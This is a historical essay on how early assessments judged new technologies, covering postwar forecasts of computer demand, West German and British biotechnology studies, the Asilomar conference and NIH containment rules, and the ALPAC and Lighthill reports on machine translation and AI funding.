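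Stibitz's caution was probably right. The study was meant to take six months and took about a year. In 1947 the Census Bureau, working with the Army and the Air Force, decided to order computers from Eckert and Mauchly. The order came to three machines. NIST's *Computer Development at the National Bureau of Standards* describes unexpected technical difficulties during 1948, which led the Bureau of Standards to build an interim computer. Eckert and Mauchly's first UNIVAC passed its acceptance tests only in March 1951. But Norberg shows that they were also short of money and spent a lot of time looking for customers, so the delay wasn't entirely technical.

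*The UNIVAC system*, by its designers Eckert, Weiner and colleagues, describes the UNIVAC as the first computer in full-scale operation that could handle letters as well as numbers. A census office or an insurance company needs names and addresses, which a machine built only for ballistic tables doesn't have to handle. The choice of first customer therefore affected the machine's design as well as the estimate of demand for it.

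Mauchly was also talking to private firms. Edmund Berkeley, an employee of the Prudential insurance company, had reviewed the field and concluded that only a general-purpose digital machine could handle the company's problems. In 1947 Eckert and Mauchly offered Prudential a system for billing premiums, studying mortality and administering group insurance. The machinery would cost $373,500, or about half that if they could spread development costs over several customers. Estimating demand at a fixed price has the further problem that the price depends on expected sales. A maker who expects to sell one machine has to charge that customer for all the development, and may well find no other buyers at that price.

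Military planners were also considering uses for computers that had little to do with the calculations already waiting to be done. In September 1948 the engineer Jay Forrester and his staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology produced *Forecast for Military Systems Using Electronic Digital Computers*. The forecast was to cover the areas where computers would be useful and the staff, money and time they would require. The request for it mentioned military and other government interest in using computers to control guided missiles. A missile in flight needs its own computer or immediate access to one, so spare capacity on a national machine would not help. The forecast deserves some suspicion, because Forrester's team was building a computer and had assembled the report quickly from material at hand. But because it began with what computers might do, it could include work that no human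 computer had ever done.

### Remarks about one, three or five computers

Several famous remarks make it seem that experts everywhere expected a handful of computers to be enough. The best documented, apart from Darwin's, is by Howard Aiken, who designed an early automatic calculator at Harvard. People have quoted him as saying that the United States would need eight or ten computers, or six, or two or three. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, confirms from documents that Aiken once said one or two would suffice, but he was talking about a special kind of use, not all the country's computing needs. People repeated the remark without that context, so his answer to something like the purchasing question was taken as a judgment of computers in general. Cohen thinks the remark was less mistaken than it looks.

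Aiken and Stibitz also sat on an expert committee on high-speed calculating machines, which the National Research Council formed in 1946 under the mathematician John von Neumann. According to the notice of its formation, now in the National Museum of American History, the committee was to study the principles and possibilities of such machines, look for ways to make them faster and distribute information. The notice does not mention estimating how many the country needed.

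The evidence for Hartree's remark is weaker. The LEO Computers Society's *Douglas Hartree* repeats a passage from Wikipedia in which he says in 1950 that Britain has computers at Cambridge, Manchester and the National Physical Laboratory, and adds, "I suppose there ought to be one in Scotland, but that's about all." The passage cites no letter, lecture or minutes. The remark is plausible because Britain had those three machines by 1950. But Hartree had introduced Lyons to the Cambridge group, and the firm was already building LEO. If he said it, he may have been thinking only of computers for research.

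The most famous remark is probably a legend. Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM supposedly said in 1943, "I think there is a world market for about five computers." Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho open their 2004 study of computer forecasts with the quotation, but write only that Watson "was quoted as saying" it. They conclude that it has misled people about what experts believed. Rosenberg's broader claim, that Watson saw no large market for computers in the late 1940s, does not depend on the number five.

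| Judgement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Womersley: nobody would need a copy of the ACE | Committee minutes, March 1946 | Official's opinion at a meeting to approve a project |
| Darwin: one machine might serve the whole country | Memorandum, 17 April 1946 | Official's opinion in a request for funds |
| Stibitz: do research before construction | Norberg's history | Expert advice for a formal survey, on readiness |
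| Aiken: one or two machines would suffice | Documents that Cohen examined | Expert's remark about a special use |
| Hartree: three machines, and perhaps one in Scotland | Later quotation without a source | Unconfirmed |
| Watson: a world market for about five | Later quotation without a source | Probably legend |

The Bureau of Standards' survey was the closest of these to a formal review, and it led to advice on how to acquire a computer. Darwin and Womersley were trying to get one built when they made their estimates. The computer therefore shows how a narrow count of existing work leads to a low estimate, but it is a poor example of a government review that rejected a technology.

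### How long the underestimates lasted

Schnaars and Carvalho read the published record from the mid-1940s to 1964 to find out whether forecasters had expected too little or too much of computers. According to the IT History Society's *The future of computers ain't what it used to be*, they found that forecasts were pessimistic in the 1940s, wildly optimistic in the 1950s and realistic from 1958. They conclude that it was only before 1950 that experts failed to foresee how computers would change people's lives. After that, expectations rose so fast that the forecasts would have been embarrassingly wrong if sales had not risen equally fast.

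The timing fits Rosenberg's explanation that people judge a technology by its primitive first versions. The Office of Naval Research's *A Survey of Automatic Digital Computers* (1953) notes that many machines that existed only as designs in 1950 were working by 1953. Forecasters in the 1950s could watch computers in use, so they relied less on lists of existing calculations.

But the optimists of the 1950s may have been lucky, since forecasters who expect too much of every new technology will occasionally be right about one. The IT History Society's article points out that wildly optimistic forecasts are wrong for most products. For example, the American telephone company AT&T greatly overestimated the demand for its video telephone and greatly underestimated the demand for mobile phones.

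The published record may also make people in the 1940s look more pessimistic about demand for computers than they were, because it would tend to leave out those who expected the most demand. These were people who planned to use computers in offices, and they had less reason than scientists to publish their ideas. Lyons's first proposals went to its own directors, and Eckert and Mauchly described Prudential's uses in a sales proposal.

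## How biotechnology was defined by fermentation and its danger by laboratory escape

West Germany's research ministry commissioned a review of biotechnology from a society of chemical engineers, who naturally saw the subject as a branch of industrial processing. At about the same time, American biologists were judging the danger of joining genes from different organisms mainly by what might escape from a laboratory.

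### The engineers' definition

West Germany set up its Federal Ministry for Research and Technology in 1972 to make industry more competitive. *Technological innovation in a corporatist state* (Jasanoff, 1985) explains that the ministry lacked the expertise to choose biotechnology projects, so it asked DECHEMA, the German society for chemical engineering, for a background study. DECHEMA finished the study in 1974, and the ministry largely followed it for several years when allocating funds.

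DECHEMA had come to biology through chemistry. In 1970 it formed a working committee on "technical biochemistry" within its committee on chemical reaction engineering. Two years later, the introduction to one of its symposia cautiously defined the subject as the technical mastery of biological processes for converting chemical substances. Kreysa and Hirche's *Die DECHEMA als Bindeglied zwischen Chemietechnik, Verfahrenstechnik und Biotechnologie* quotes this definition and calls the 1974 study the world's first on biotechnology.

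The 1972 definition covers brewing and making penicillin from mould. It excludes altering a bacterium's genes to find out what they do, even if a drug company later depends on the result, because that work does not convert chemical substances.

DECHEMA's choice of experts had a similar bias. Its group included scientists from universities and the leading chemical and drug companies, and three members from state-supported research institutes. It left out smaller companies, arguing that they could not use federal research money effectively. Jasanoff notes that the group also had no scientists doing basic biochemical research.

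She nevertheless describes the study's definition of biotechnology as very broad, and she is right about the uses it covered. By 1979 the resulting programme had 11 priority areas and covered chemicals, drugs, food, farming, energy, waste and mining. DECHEMA therefore considered many uses, avoiding ALPAC's mistake of looking at one kind of customer. But it treated them mostly as applications of established industrial methods, and gave much less attention to the basic science that might produce new methods. "Fermentation" is a fair short description of the established methods, although the experts had more in mind than beer and cheese.

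There were good reasons for the emphasis on fermentation. German brewers and food companies had little interest in the new biological processes, and the chemical and drug companies were still committed to chemical synthesis, so the ministry first had to get industry to use biology at all. DECHEMA also began its study in 1972, a year before the American researchers Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated their method of recombining DNA. The group could have mentioned the method, but had almost no results from which to judge it.

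### What the ministry paid for

West German federal spending on biotechnology grew from a few million marks a year at the start of the 1970s to 42 million in 1977. In a single year in the middle of the decade, it rose from 20 million to 39 million. At one point, West Germany was spending ten times as much public money on the field as Britain or France. The government had not rejected biotechnology, so any complaint has to be about where the money went.

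About two-thirds went to individual projects. One of the largest was a process for growing single-cell protein, which is food or animal feed made from microbes. The chemical company Hoechst developed it with two smaller firms, and the ministry committed 10 million marks in the first two years. The process worked, and Hoechst claimed the product was good enough for people to eat, but it was expensive to make. One assessment found that large-scale production might be profitable only where energy and waste materials were cheap and ordinary protein feeds were scarce.

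Jasanoff doubts that Hoechst needed the subsidy, since its research budget exceeded a billion marks a year. The government began funding the project before it formally adopted the biotechnology programme, so DECHEMA's study can't have been the original reason for the funding.

The ministry also supported research on cleaning waste water, extracting minerals with microbes and producing gas from plant and animal waste. By the early 1980s, West Germany had about 45 biogas plants in operation and more than 30 under construction. The ministry supported medical research too, including work on interferons, proteins that many people then hoped would treat viral diseases and cancer.

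The remaining third went mainly to a research centre in Braunschweig, which had started as a molecular biology institute funded by the Volkswagen Foundation. The federal government was reluctant to take on another centre for basic research, and agreed only after the institute had become more practical. In 1975 the institute replaced "molecular-biological" in its name with "biotechnological", according to Schramm's *Doppelhelix und triple helix*. One of its ten departments was still devoted to molecular biology, but the new name suggests that the government wanted to fund practical work.

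### Whether the study delayed German genetic engineering

In May 1981 Hoechst agreed to give Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston about $70 million over ten years for a new department of molecular biology. This embarrassed the ministry, which had helped the company enter biotechnology only to see it invest in American science. Three months later, the ministry told parliament that basic research was important and that biologists, chemists, doctors and engineers needed to cooperate more. Jasanoff points out that these themes were conspicuously missing from earlier government statements. Molecular biology had not been a prominent part of the ministry's funding before then.

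She argues that reliance on established organisations such as DECHEMA discouraged structural changes, mostly new kinds of company and closer links between universities and industry, that could have made Germany competitive earlier. She finds it "tempting" to attribute the slow federal response to DECHEMA, the trade associations and the unions together, but says it is too early for a final verdict. Her conclusion falls well short of claiming that a definition written by engineers in 1974 made Germany lose its place in genetic engineering.

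Other causes look at least as important. Small new companies led the way in the United States, but West Germany had none. Its three big commercial banks had neither the inclination nor the expertise to finance risky companies. In 1975 a group of 29 banks formed a company to lend to innovators, but it lost money in its early years and did not concentrate on biotechnology. Professors were civil servants who usually had to pay for their own patents. Two prominent German microbiologists joined the scientific board of Biogen, a Swiss company that began with American venture capital, which suggests money was a bigger obstacle for some scientists than their attitude to business.

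The German Research Foundation, not the ministry, was the main source of money for basic science. The Max Planck institutes also had their own programmes, and their plant research institute in Cologne was a leader in plant genetics. A different DECHEMA study might have moved some of the ministry's money towards gene research, but German molecular biology did not depend on that money.

East Germany offers a rough comparison, because DECHEMA's study did not guide its spending. Schramm finds that the East German state placed its first contracts for biotechnology in the mid-1970s, including some for genetic engineering, but gave the field priority only in the early 1980s. In 1985 a research director at one of the country's chemical combines complained that it had still not mastered the new techniques. East Germany's planned economy had problems of its own, so DECHEMA's study may still have contributed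 to West Germany's delay, but the comparison does show that a German state could be late without following the study.

Germany was late to develop the new biotechnology. Dolata (1994), in *Internationales Innovationsmanagement*, still described it as a comparatively new field for the large German chemical and drug companies. AICGS (2011), an American institute for German studies, attributes the apparent stagnation before a boom in the late 1990s to strict regulation, scarce venture capital and a shortage of academic entrepreneurs. In 2001, according to Schramm, American biotechnology companies had about 13 times as many employees as German ones and 30 times the revenue. But genetically engineered drugs still made up only 6.6% of world drug sales that year, so for a long time a plan that concentrated on older methods neglected only a small part of the market.

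The study seems to have reinforced the ministry's existing preference for applied work. The sources do not support the stronger claim that it caused the late start.

### The Spinks report

Britain's main official study of biotechnology appeared in March 1980. A joint working party of two government advisory bodies and the Royal Society wrote it under Alfred Spinks, a former research director of Imperial Chemical Industries. Hansard (1980) lists the deputy chairman as William Henderson, who chaired the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which oversaw the safety of British experiments on genes. Like DECHEMA, the British put people from the chemical industry in a strong position, but Henderson dealt with genetic engineering every week.

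The working party defined biotechnology as "the application of biological organisms, systems or processes to manufacturing and service industries". The definition is not limited to any method, so it covers both new ways of altering organisms and old ways of growing them. The working party also foresaw biotechnology "creating wholly novel industries", in a passage that the Government of Canada (1985) later quoted with approval.

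Its practical proposals were modest by comparison. Parliamentary questions from February 1980 mention a limited number of university centres, 20 new posts over five years and £2 million for laboratories (Hansard). West Germany, which used a more old-fashioned definition, had been spending more than that every year since the mid-1970s.

By 1980, the British needed little foresight to put genetic engineering near the centre of the subject. They were writing six years after DECHEMA, and an American company had announced in 1978 that bacteria could make human insulin.

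The Dutch study *Biotechnology* (van Apeldoorn, 1981) covered more than a narrow definition of the field would suggest. It reported a certain consensus that biotechnology meant production processes using micro-organisms and cells, which usually excluded medical technology and traditional crop breeding. But the study included genetic engineering and gave agriculture its own chapter. It defined the new field as the integrated application of microbiology, biochemistry and process technology. The European Federation of Biotechnology's definition, as Kreysa and Hirche gave it in the 1990s, is very similar but adds genetic technology to the disciplines.

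### From a pause to a set of rules

Leading researchers in recombinant DNA were the first to raise the alarm about it. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences under the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. The committee was most concerned about bacteria that might acquire resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and about DNA from animal viruses. It had no evidence that anyone had been harmed, but it argued that nobody knew enough about the risk and asked for an international meeting.

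About 150 scientists from several countries met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, issued detailed guidelines based on this principle in June 1976.

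The guidelines specified two kinds of barrier, physical and biological. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, P3 required controlled air flow and safety cabinets, and P4 was an isolated building or suite with airlocks and sealed cabinets. Biological containment had three levels and relied on bacteria that could not live long outside a laboratory. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12. EK2 was a weakened version, in which no more than one cell in 100 million should preserve the inserted DNA under conditions like those outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 strain whose weakness had been confirmed by tests in animals and other natural settings.

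Researchers could trade one kind of barrier against the other, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let *N* be the number of bacteria in an experiment, *p* the fraction that get past the physical barriers and *s* the fraction of those that survive outside. The expected number of survivors is

*E* = *N* × *p* × *s*

A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria. Suppose that one in a million escapes, and that one in 100 million of those survives. Then

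*E* = 10¹² × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01

On these figures, such an experiment would release one survivor in every hundred attempts. A laboratory with barriers 100 times as good could use bacteria 100 times as hardy and get the same result. *E* also rises in proportion to *N*, which explains why the guidelines normally prohibited cultures of more than ten litres if the inserted DNA was known to make something harmful.

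NIH then had to decide how much containment each experiment needed. It assumed that DNA from animals closely related to humans was more likely to carry something that could infect humans. So it required either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2 for experiments with random pieces of primate DNA, but only P3 with EK2 for those with DNA from other mammals. Researchers who had purified a piece of DNA and shown that it contained no harmful genes could use containment one step lower.

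The tables were less exact than they look. *E* measures exposure, and nobody knew how much harm one surviving bacterium would do. The ranking by closeness to humans was an educated guess. This was a reasonable start because the members could check whether their bacteria were as weak as they hoped, and change the levels if they learned more.

### What the scientists set aside

David Baltimore, a biologist and one of the organisers, told participants at the opening of the conference that they would not discuss biological weapons or the alteration of human genes. The scientists concentrated on laboratory accidents and the release of harmful organisms. *Debating the “Unresolved Potential Dangers of Genetic Engineering”*, a history of the later West German dispute, says that ethical questions were secondary to these scientists. The NIH guidelines prohibited the deliberate release of altered organisms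 into the environment, which postponed the question of how to judge such a release.

Sheldon Krimsky argues in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) that the organisers shaped the outcome by defining the problem as a technical one. If the danger was an escaped microbe, the people best qualified to deal with it were the biologists who wanted to do the experiments. Susan Wright makes a related argument in *Molecular Politics* (1994) but gives more weight to the interests of research institutions and, later, of industry. In a 2015 essay on Asilomar's legacy, Benjamin Hurlbut objects to its reputation as a model. He argues that governments have learned from it to let scientists say which future dangers are worth discussing, so public debate always comes late.

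Berg and other organisers have replied that agreement was possible because the question was limited. They had less than four days to make an urgent decision about experiments that researchers were waiting to resume. Even with this limited agenda, the committee had to write its statement overnight before the last session. The same people probably could not have agreed on weapons and human heredity in the time available. Some of the wider questions also looked remote, since nobody in 1975 could reliably change a gene in a human embryo.

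This is a good defence of the conference but a weaker one of what followed. Scientists could have dealt with laboratory safety first and asked others to take up the remaining questions. NIH was badly placed to address those questions because it funded research and had no authority over armies or factories. Its guidelines bound only the institutions it funded, though companies followed them voluntarily.

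Weapons turned out to be the most serious omission. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and sent scientists to Asilomar, but it was already building a secret weapons programme that used the new genetics. Containment rules could not prevent this. Someone who removes an organism on purpose makes *p* equal to 1 in the formula above, and will not choose a strain that dies outdoors. Since one dangerous use is enough to make a technology dangerous, even a good estimate of accidental escape was a poor guide to the total hazard. A few more sessions at Asilomar, however, probably would not have changed Soviet policy.

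About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the anniversary of the first conference. The organisers added biological weapons, organisms designed for use outside containment, and AI to the programme, evidently because they thought the first conference's limits no longer suited the subject. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a 2025 history of the German and American debates, shows that German experts began discussing laboratory safety soon after the first conference, not much later as had been supposed, and that their discussion closely resembled the American one. The narrow first question was therefore not peculiar to one meeting or country. In Britain, the pause had prompted a working party under Lord Ashby, which reported a month before the first conference. Dixon (1975), in *Tailored genes*, was surprised by how little attention the newspapers gave the report.

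### How the rules became looser

Researchers soon had better evidence about K-12, the laboratory strain. In June 1977 infectious disease specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that inserting foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a bacterium that could cause an epidemic, because it lacked too many of the necessary abilities. That year other biologists discovered that animal genes often contain interruptions that bacteria can't process, which meant bacteria were less likely to make an animal protein by accident. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that live bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus had not infected mice.

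NIH lowered many of the required containment levels in a revision that took effect in January 1979 and kept relaxing the rules, exempting most experiments with E. coli K-12 by the early 1980s. No one had traced an illness to recombinant DNA, although a lack of known accidents is weaker evidence of safety than a direct test, especially when researchers have been working under strict precautions.

Wright thinks the evidence does not fully explain the change. She argues that the experts at Falmouth and two related meetings concentrated on whether K-12 could cause an epidemic and paid less attention to smaller harms, such as illness among laboratory workers. Some of the purified DNA in the mouse studies was also infectious, though the live bacteria were not. Meanwhile, universities feared legislation, and companies were becoming interested in the technique.

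She is right that a finding about one feeble strain, K-12, could not establish the safety of every organism. But most researchers were using that strain, and NIH kept stricter rules for experiments it considered more dangerous. Relaxing the rules for K-12 was a sensible response to what people had learned, but treating that decision as a verdict on recombinant DNA in general would have been a mistake.

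In February 1978, West Germany adopted guidelines modelled on NIH's that were binding only on federally funded projects. The research ministry then proposed a law that would also cover private laboratories. It dropped the proposal after many of the experts at a 1979 hearing objected and industry and the universities had agreed to follow the guidelines.

In 1982 a DECHEMA working group also addressed the hazards of industrial biotechnology in *Safe Biotechnology*, a study of the use and disposal of cells and live microbes. According to Jasanoff, the group did not consider poisonous or explosive substances that biological processes might produce, and concluded that existing law was sufficient. The engineers were considering factories rather than laboratories, but they still looked mainly at escaping organisms. Jasanoff observes that such groups tend to discuss risks that experts can easily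 identify and control.

In 1976, 30 US representatives asked for a study of recombinant DNA. The resulting assessment, OTA's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981), was broader than their request, covering classical breeding as well as molecular genetics, and plants and animals as well as microbes. Readers could therefore compare recombinant DNA with older ways of changing an organism, which the Asilomar rules gave them little reason to do.

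### Regulating the product

By the early 1980s, researchers wanted to test altered organisms outdoors. In 1983 NIH approved a trial of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. Opponents sued because NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects, and a federal judge stopped the trial in 1984. The researchers carried it out in 1987. NIH's containment levels had been of little help in judging the trial, because they were based on how quickly an organism would die outside the laboratory and these bacteria were designed to live on potato leaves.

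The US government responded in June 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, the best argument for judging a technology by its uses. The White House science office, which issued it, decided that existing laws were mostly adequate and that agencies should regulate products according to their characteristics and purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate drugs and food, the Department of Agriculture would regulate plants that might become pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency would regulate pesticides and many microbes used for other purposes.

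Insulin shows how well judging biotechnology product by product can work. Bacteria make it in a closed vessel, and the patient injects a purified protein. The FDA needs to know whether the protein is pure and controls blood sugar, and it can find out with the same methods it uses for other drugs. It approved human insulin from altered bacteria in 1982. A crop that resists insects raises different questions, such as what else it kills and whether it breeds with its wild relatives. A single verdict on gene splicing would have been much too strict for the insulin or much too lax for the crop.

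An agency that judges each product by its own use avoids judging a whole technology by one application, which caused trouble in the earlier cases. It can also treat equal risks equally. A plant breeder may produce a poisonous vegetable by ordinary crossing, and it would harm the people who ate it even though no one had spliced its genes.

The European Community took a different approach in its two 1990 directives, on the contained use and deliberate release of genetically modified organisms. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* explains that both focused on the technique rather than the properties of the organism. Jasanoff (2005), in *In the democracies of DNA*, sees such choices as ways of placing new organisms either among familiar, manageable things or among unknown and unacceptable ones. One practical advantage of the European approach is that an organism doesn't escape review just because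 its use fits no existing law. Its weakness is that the law applies to harmless and harmful organisms alike until someone has determined which are which.

Britain's 1978 rules covered only laboratory work, according to Stewart's *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering*, and its regulators later proposed extending them. In Germany, scientists were still debating the hazards of genetically altered organisms actively enough in 1993 that Gloede, Bechmann and colleagues opened their assessment for parliament, *Biologische Sicherheit bei der Nutzung der Gentechnik*, with that debate.

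The American framework was less purely about products than its supporters suggest. The Environmental Protection Agency gave special attention to microbes that combined genes from different genera, a criterion that partly reflects how they were made. The Department of Agriculture's rules covered plants that contained material from a known pest. Many early engineered crops did, because developers often used a plant-infecting bacterium to insert the genes. In 2016 the department decided that its rules did not cover a mushroom that a researcher had gene-edited to slow browning, since it contained no such material. The mushroom was probably harmless, but the department did not have to assess its safety to reach that decision.

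### The limits of a list

Regulating by product also assumes that somebody brings the product to a regulator. A company has to do this before it can sell a drug, but a person who wants to make a weapon will not. To prevent deliberate misuse, the United States has relied heavily on a list of dangerous microbes and toxins. Laboratories that hold anything on the list must register, keep it secure and let the government check their staff.

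In 2006 a National Academies committee led by the physicians Stanley Lemon and David Relman found that such a list was too narrow a basis for thinking about the threat. Its report, *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences*, recommended considering the properties that make an organism or toxin dangerous and how new techniques might change them. Organisms were listed because people already knew they were harmful, but the committee expected more of the possible dangers to come from things nobody had listed as researchers became better at altering and making biological material.

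The committee's criticism resembles the objection to estimating the need for computers from existing calculations alone. But the consequences are more serious here, because people may die if an assessment overlooks a hazard, whereas a manufacturer that overlooks a customer loses a sale.

Dangerous properties are much harder to write into law than the names of organisms. A laboratory manager can check a list in a few minutes, whereas deciding whether a new organism is dangerous takes expert judgement, and experts may disagree. A government that replaced its list with a general duty to avoid anything dangerous would leave honest researchers unsure of what the law required. The committee's finding is a good reason to look beyond the list when assessing new techniques, but not to abolish it.

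## What the reports caused, and what hindsight adds

Popular histories often blame ALPAC for ending American research on machine translation and Lighthill for ending British research on artificial intelligence. They usually add that later progress proved both reports wrong. One way to test whether the reports ended this research is to check when its funding stopped.

### Machine translation funding before and after 1966

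ALPAC estimated that US agencies had been spending about $2 million a year on machine translation. Hutchins (2014) writes in *The history of machine translation in a nutshell* that the report virtually ended American research on the subject for more than a decade. But many of the projects had closed before the committee published its report. The dates below come from *Machine Translation in North America* and Hutchins's earlier article on ALPAC.

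| Project | What happened |
|---|---|
| University of Washington | Ended in 1962 |
| University of Michigan | Ended in 1962 |
| National Bureau of Standards | Ended in 1963 |
| Georgetown University | No funding after 1963 |
| Harvard University | Ended in 1964 |
| University of California, Berkeley | Ended in 1964 |
| IBM Research Center | Ended in 1966 |
| Bunker-Ramo Corporation | Ended in 1967 |
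| Wayne State University | Ended in 1972 |
| University of Texas | Ended in 1975, revived in 1978 with money from Siemens |

Six of these ten projects had ended or lost their funding before ALPAC reported in November 1966, and two others lasted at least six years after it. Georgetown, whose system the committee criticised by name, lost its support at about the time the agencies asked for advice. The sponsors were already worried about the lack of progress, which probably explains both the early closures and the decision to appoint a committee.

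ALPAC seems to have had more effect on projects that never started. Hutchins writes that substantial American funding did not return for about 20 years, and that for a long time an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful". As late as 1984, a conference panel was titled "When is the next ALPAC report due?" Without the report, some of the closed projects would probably have had successors. The report also discouraged research in Europe and the Soviet Union, although groups in Canada, France and Germany carried on.

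### Machine translation after ALPAC

ALPAC printed output from four systems, one of which came from a small company called Computer Concepts. Its founder, Peter Toma, had left the Georgetown project in 1962 and went on to develop a successor called Systran. The US Air Force installed Systran in 1970 to translate Russian, four years after ALPAC had found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. Slocum (1984) explains that government agencies kept using such systems because they had no other way to get information from Russian sources so quickly. The committee had compared the machine mainly with human translation, but these readers would often have had to wait for a human translation.

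The European Commission installed Systran in 1976. Evaluators working for the Commission rated its unedited translations from English into French about 45% intelligible that year and 78% in 1978. That was still well short of human translation, but a large improvement for a method many Americans had given up on.

In Canada, a group at Montreal University built METEO, which translated weather forecasts from English into French and went into daily use in 1977. Forecasts use a small vocabulary and short, repetitive sentences. At first METEO translated about 80% of the sentences by itself and passed the rest to a person. The same group then tried to translate aircraft maintenance manuals, which was much harder. An evaluation in 1980 found that machine translation followed by human revision cost more than human translation, and the government stopped the project in 1981. This result was similar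 to ALPAC's, but an assessment of the group's methods based only on the manuals would have missed their success with weather forecasts.

From the mid-1970s, according to Hutchins, most of the demand came from multilingual administrations and international companies, which wanted commercial and technical documents in the main languages of trade. In the late 1990s, free services such as Babelfish brought in ordinary Internet users, who wanted instant translations and cared less about quality. ALPAC had not tried to measure this latent demand. It took about 30 years to appear on a large scale, and it depended on the Internet, which nobody could have included in a cost comparison in 1966.

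Until about 1990 most translation systems relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules. Researchers at IBM who had worked on speech recognition instead had a computer estimate how likely each French word was to correspond to each English one, using the records of the Canadian parliament, which are in both languages. *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown et al., 1990) reported a test on 73 French sentences with a very small vocabulary, in which 48% of the translations were acceptable. In 1993 the US defence research agency tested a later version, Candide, against Systran. On scales from 0 to 1, judges rated Candide higher for fluency (0.58 against 0.54) but lower for preserving the meaning (0.67 against 0.74).

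Statistical methods eventually became the dominant approach to machine translation. Researchers also gained an automatic way to measure progress in 2002, when IBM introduced BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine's wording matches that of human translations. On a standard English-to-French test, a good statistical system scored 33.3. In 2014 Google researchers reached 34.8 with a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numerical weights. In 2017 *Attention Is All You Need* introduced a new network design, the transformer, and reported a score of 41.8. The transformer's main test was translation, the application ALPAC had found discouraging. Most large AI models now use some form of this design, including those that write software and prove theorems.

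In 2025 the main annual contest in machine translation covered 30 language pairs. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports automatic scores for the following year's entries. Translations that people produced by post-editing came first or second in every language pair they entered, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations that people wrote from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, so many machine systems scored above them. Automatic scores can favour certain kinds of wording, and the official human ratings were still to come. Even so, these results clearly differ from those of Carroll's experiment for ALPAC, in which every machine translation was worse on average than every human one. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) refers in its subtitle to an "Era of Human-Level Systems".

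### Whether more money would have brought this sooner

More money after 1966 would probably have improved the older kind of system. Systran descended from American work of the early 1960s, and its translations quickly became more intelligible once a large customer paid for improvements. The United States could plausibly have had several such systems by the early 1970s. It could also have had better tests of translation quality, since ALPAC's first recommendation was to support practical methods for evaluating translations. Computing power was not the main obstacle to a metric like BLEU, which requires little more than counting matching words.

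Statistical translation would have been much harder to develop sooner. It relied on large collections of texts with their human translations, which became increasingly available only in the 1990s (Hutchins 2010, *Machine Translation*). However, a determined sponsor could have created such a collection earlier. The Canadian records that IBM used contained about 100 million words in each language. At ALPAC's figure of $4.09 per 1,000 words for typing Russian text into a computer, typing both halves of a collection that size would have cost about $820,000. That was less than half of one year's research spending, and the agencies already had a great many translated Russian documents.

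Computing power was the larger obstacle. In the 1990 test, IBM's researchers allowed 1,000 English words and 1,700 French ones, or 1.7 million possible pairs. Storing one number for each pair would take about 6.8 million bytes, but a large computer in the mid-1960s had roughly 1 million bytes of main memory. Programmers could have left out unlikely pairs and kept the rest on tape, but the computer would still have had to go through the text repeatedly. A vocabulary of 1,000 words is also far too small for a scientific paper. Brown and colleagues thought that weak computers and a lack of machine-readable text had caused earlier statistical attempts to fail. They noted that computers in 1990 were about 100,000 times as fast as in 1950.

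The transformer could not have been trained on the computers of 1966. Training its larger version took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1966 could perform about 3 million a second, so it would have needed roughly 240,000 years.

The methods that eventually worked also came largely from outside the field that ALPAC had reviewed. The IBM group brought its methods from speech recognition, and the neural networks drew a good deal on work on images. A bigger budget for machine translation might have kept more linguists writing rules without producing these methods any sooner. Generous funding could perhaps have brought statistical translation forward by a few years, but it is hard to argue for decades.

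### What happened to British AI

The claim that Lighthill ended AI research in Britain is harder to test, because good figures for the cuts are scarce. Bushell calls the report's impact "seismic" and writes that money for basic AI research dried up quickly, but he doesn't give amounts. Many researchers certainly found the following years lean, and some left for the United States, but the Science Research Council did not shut the field down.

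Edinburgh was in trouble before Lighthill began. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who handled much of the department's administration, left in 1970 for Bristol, where the Medical Research Council was paying for a new laboratory. His colleagues then quarrelled over who should take over that work and who could use the computers. The quarrel became so serious that the university considered moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. Longuet-Higgins resigned in 1974 and went to Sussex, where he did important work on computer vision. Bushell thinks his support for Lighthill probably hastened the move.

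In 1974 Edinburgh reorganised the work into a Department of Artificial Intelligence and put Michie in charge of a small separate unit. Robotics suffered badly, but work on reasoning did better. By 1977 David Warren and his colleagues had produced a fast version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, for the DEC-10. This was the same family of computer as the PDP-10 that Michie had called essential in his reply to Lighthill, so at least some of the researchers got the equipment they had wanted.

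The council commissioned another review in 1982 from Peter Swinnerton-Dyer and Roger Needham, who had largely agreed with Lighthill ten years earlier. They recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, according to Agar's notes. Lighthill wrote in a letter that November that the changes after his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", because they let the main work proceed while Michie moved to the sidelines. He was defending his own record, and a flourishing department would not normally need such an upgrade. But he had a point about the quarrels, because more money alone would not have settled them.

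The report therefore probably reduced support for basic AI research, especially robotics. It can't fully explain Edinburgh's decline, since two of the people who had come there to develop the field had their own reasons to leave.

### Cuts in the United States

American funding also became less generous in the 1970s, mostly for reasons unrelated to Lighthill. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research that had no direct relationship to a military function. The department's Advanced Research Projects Agency, the main American sponsor of AI, began to demand more practical results.

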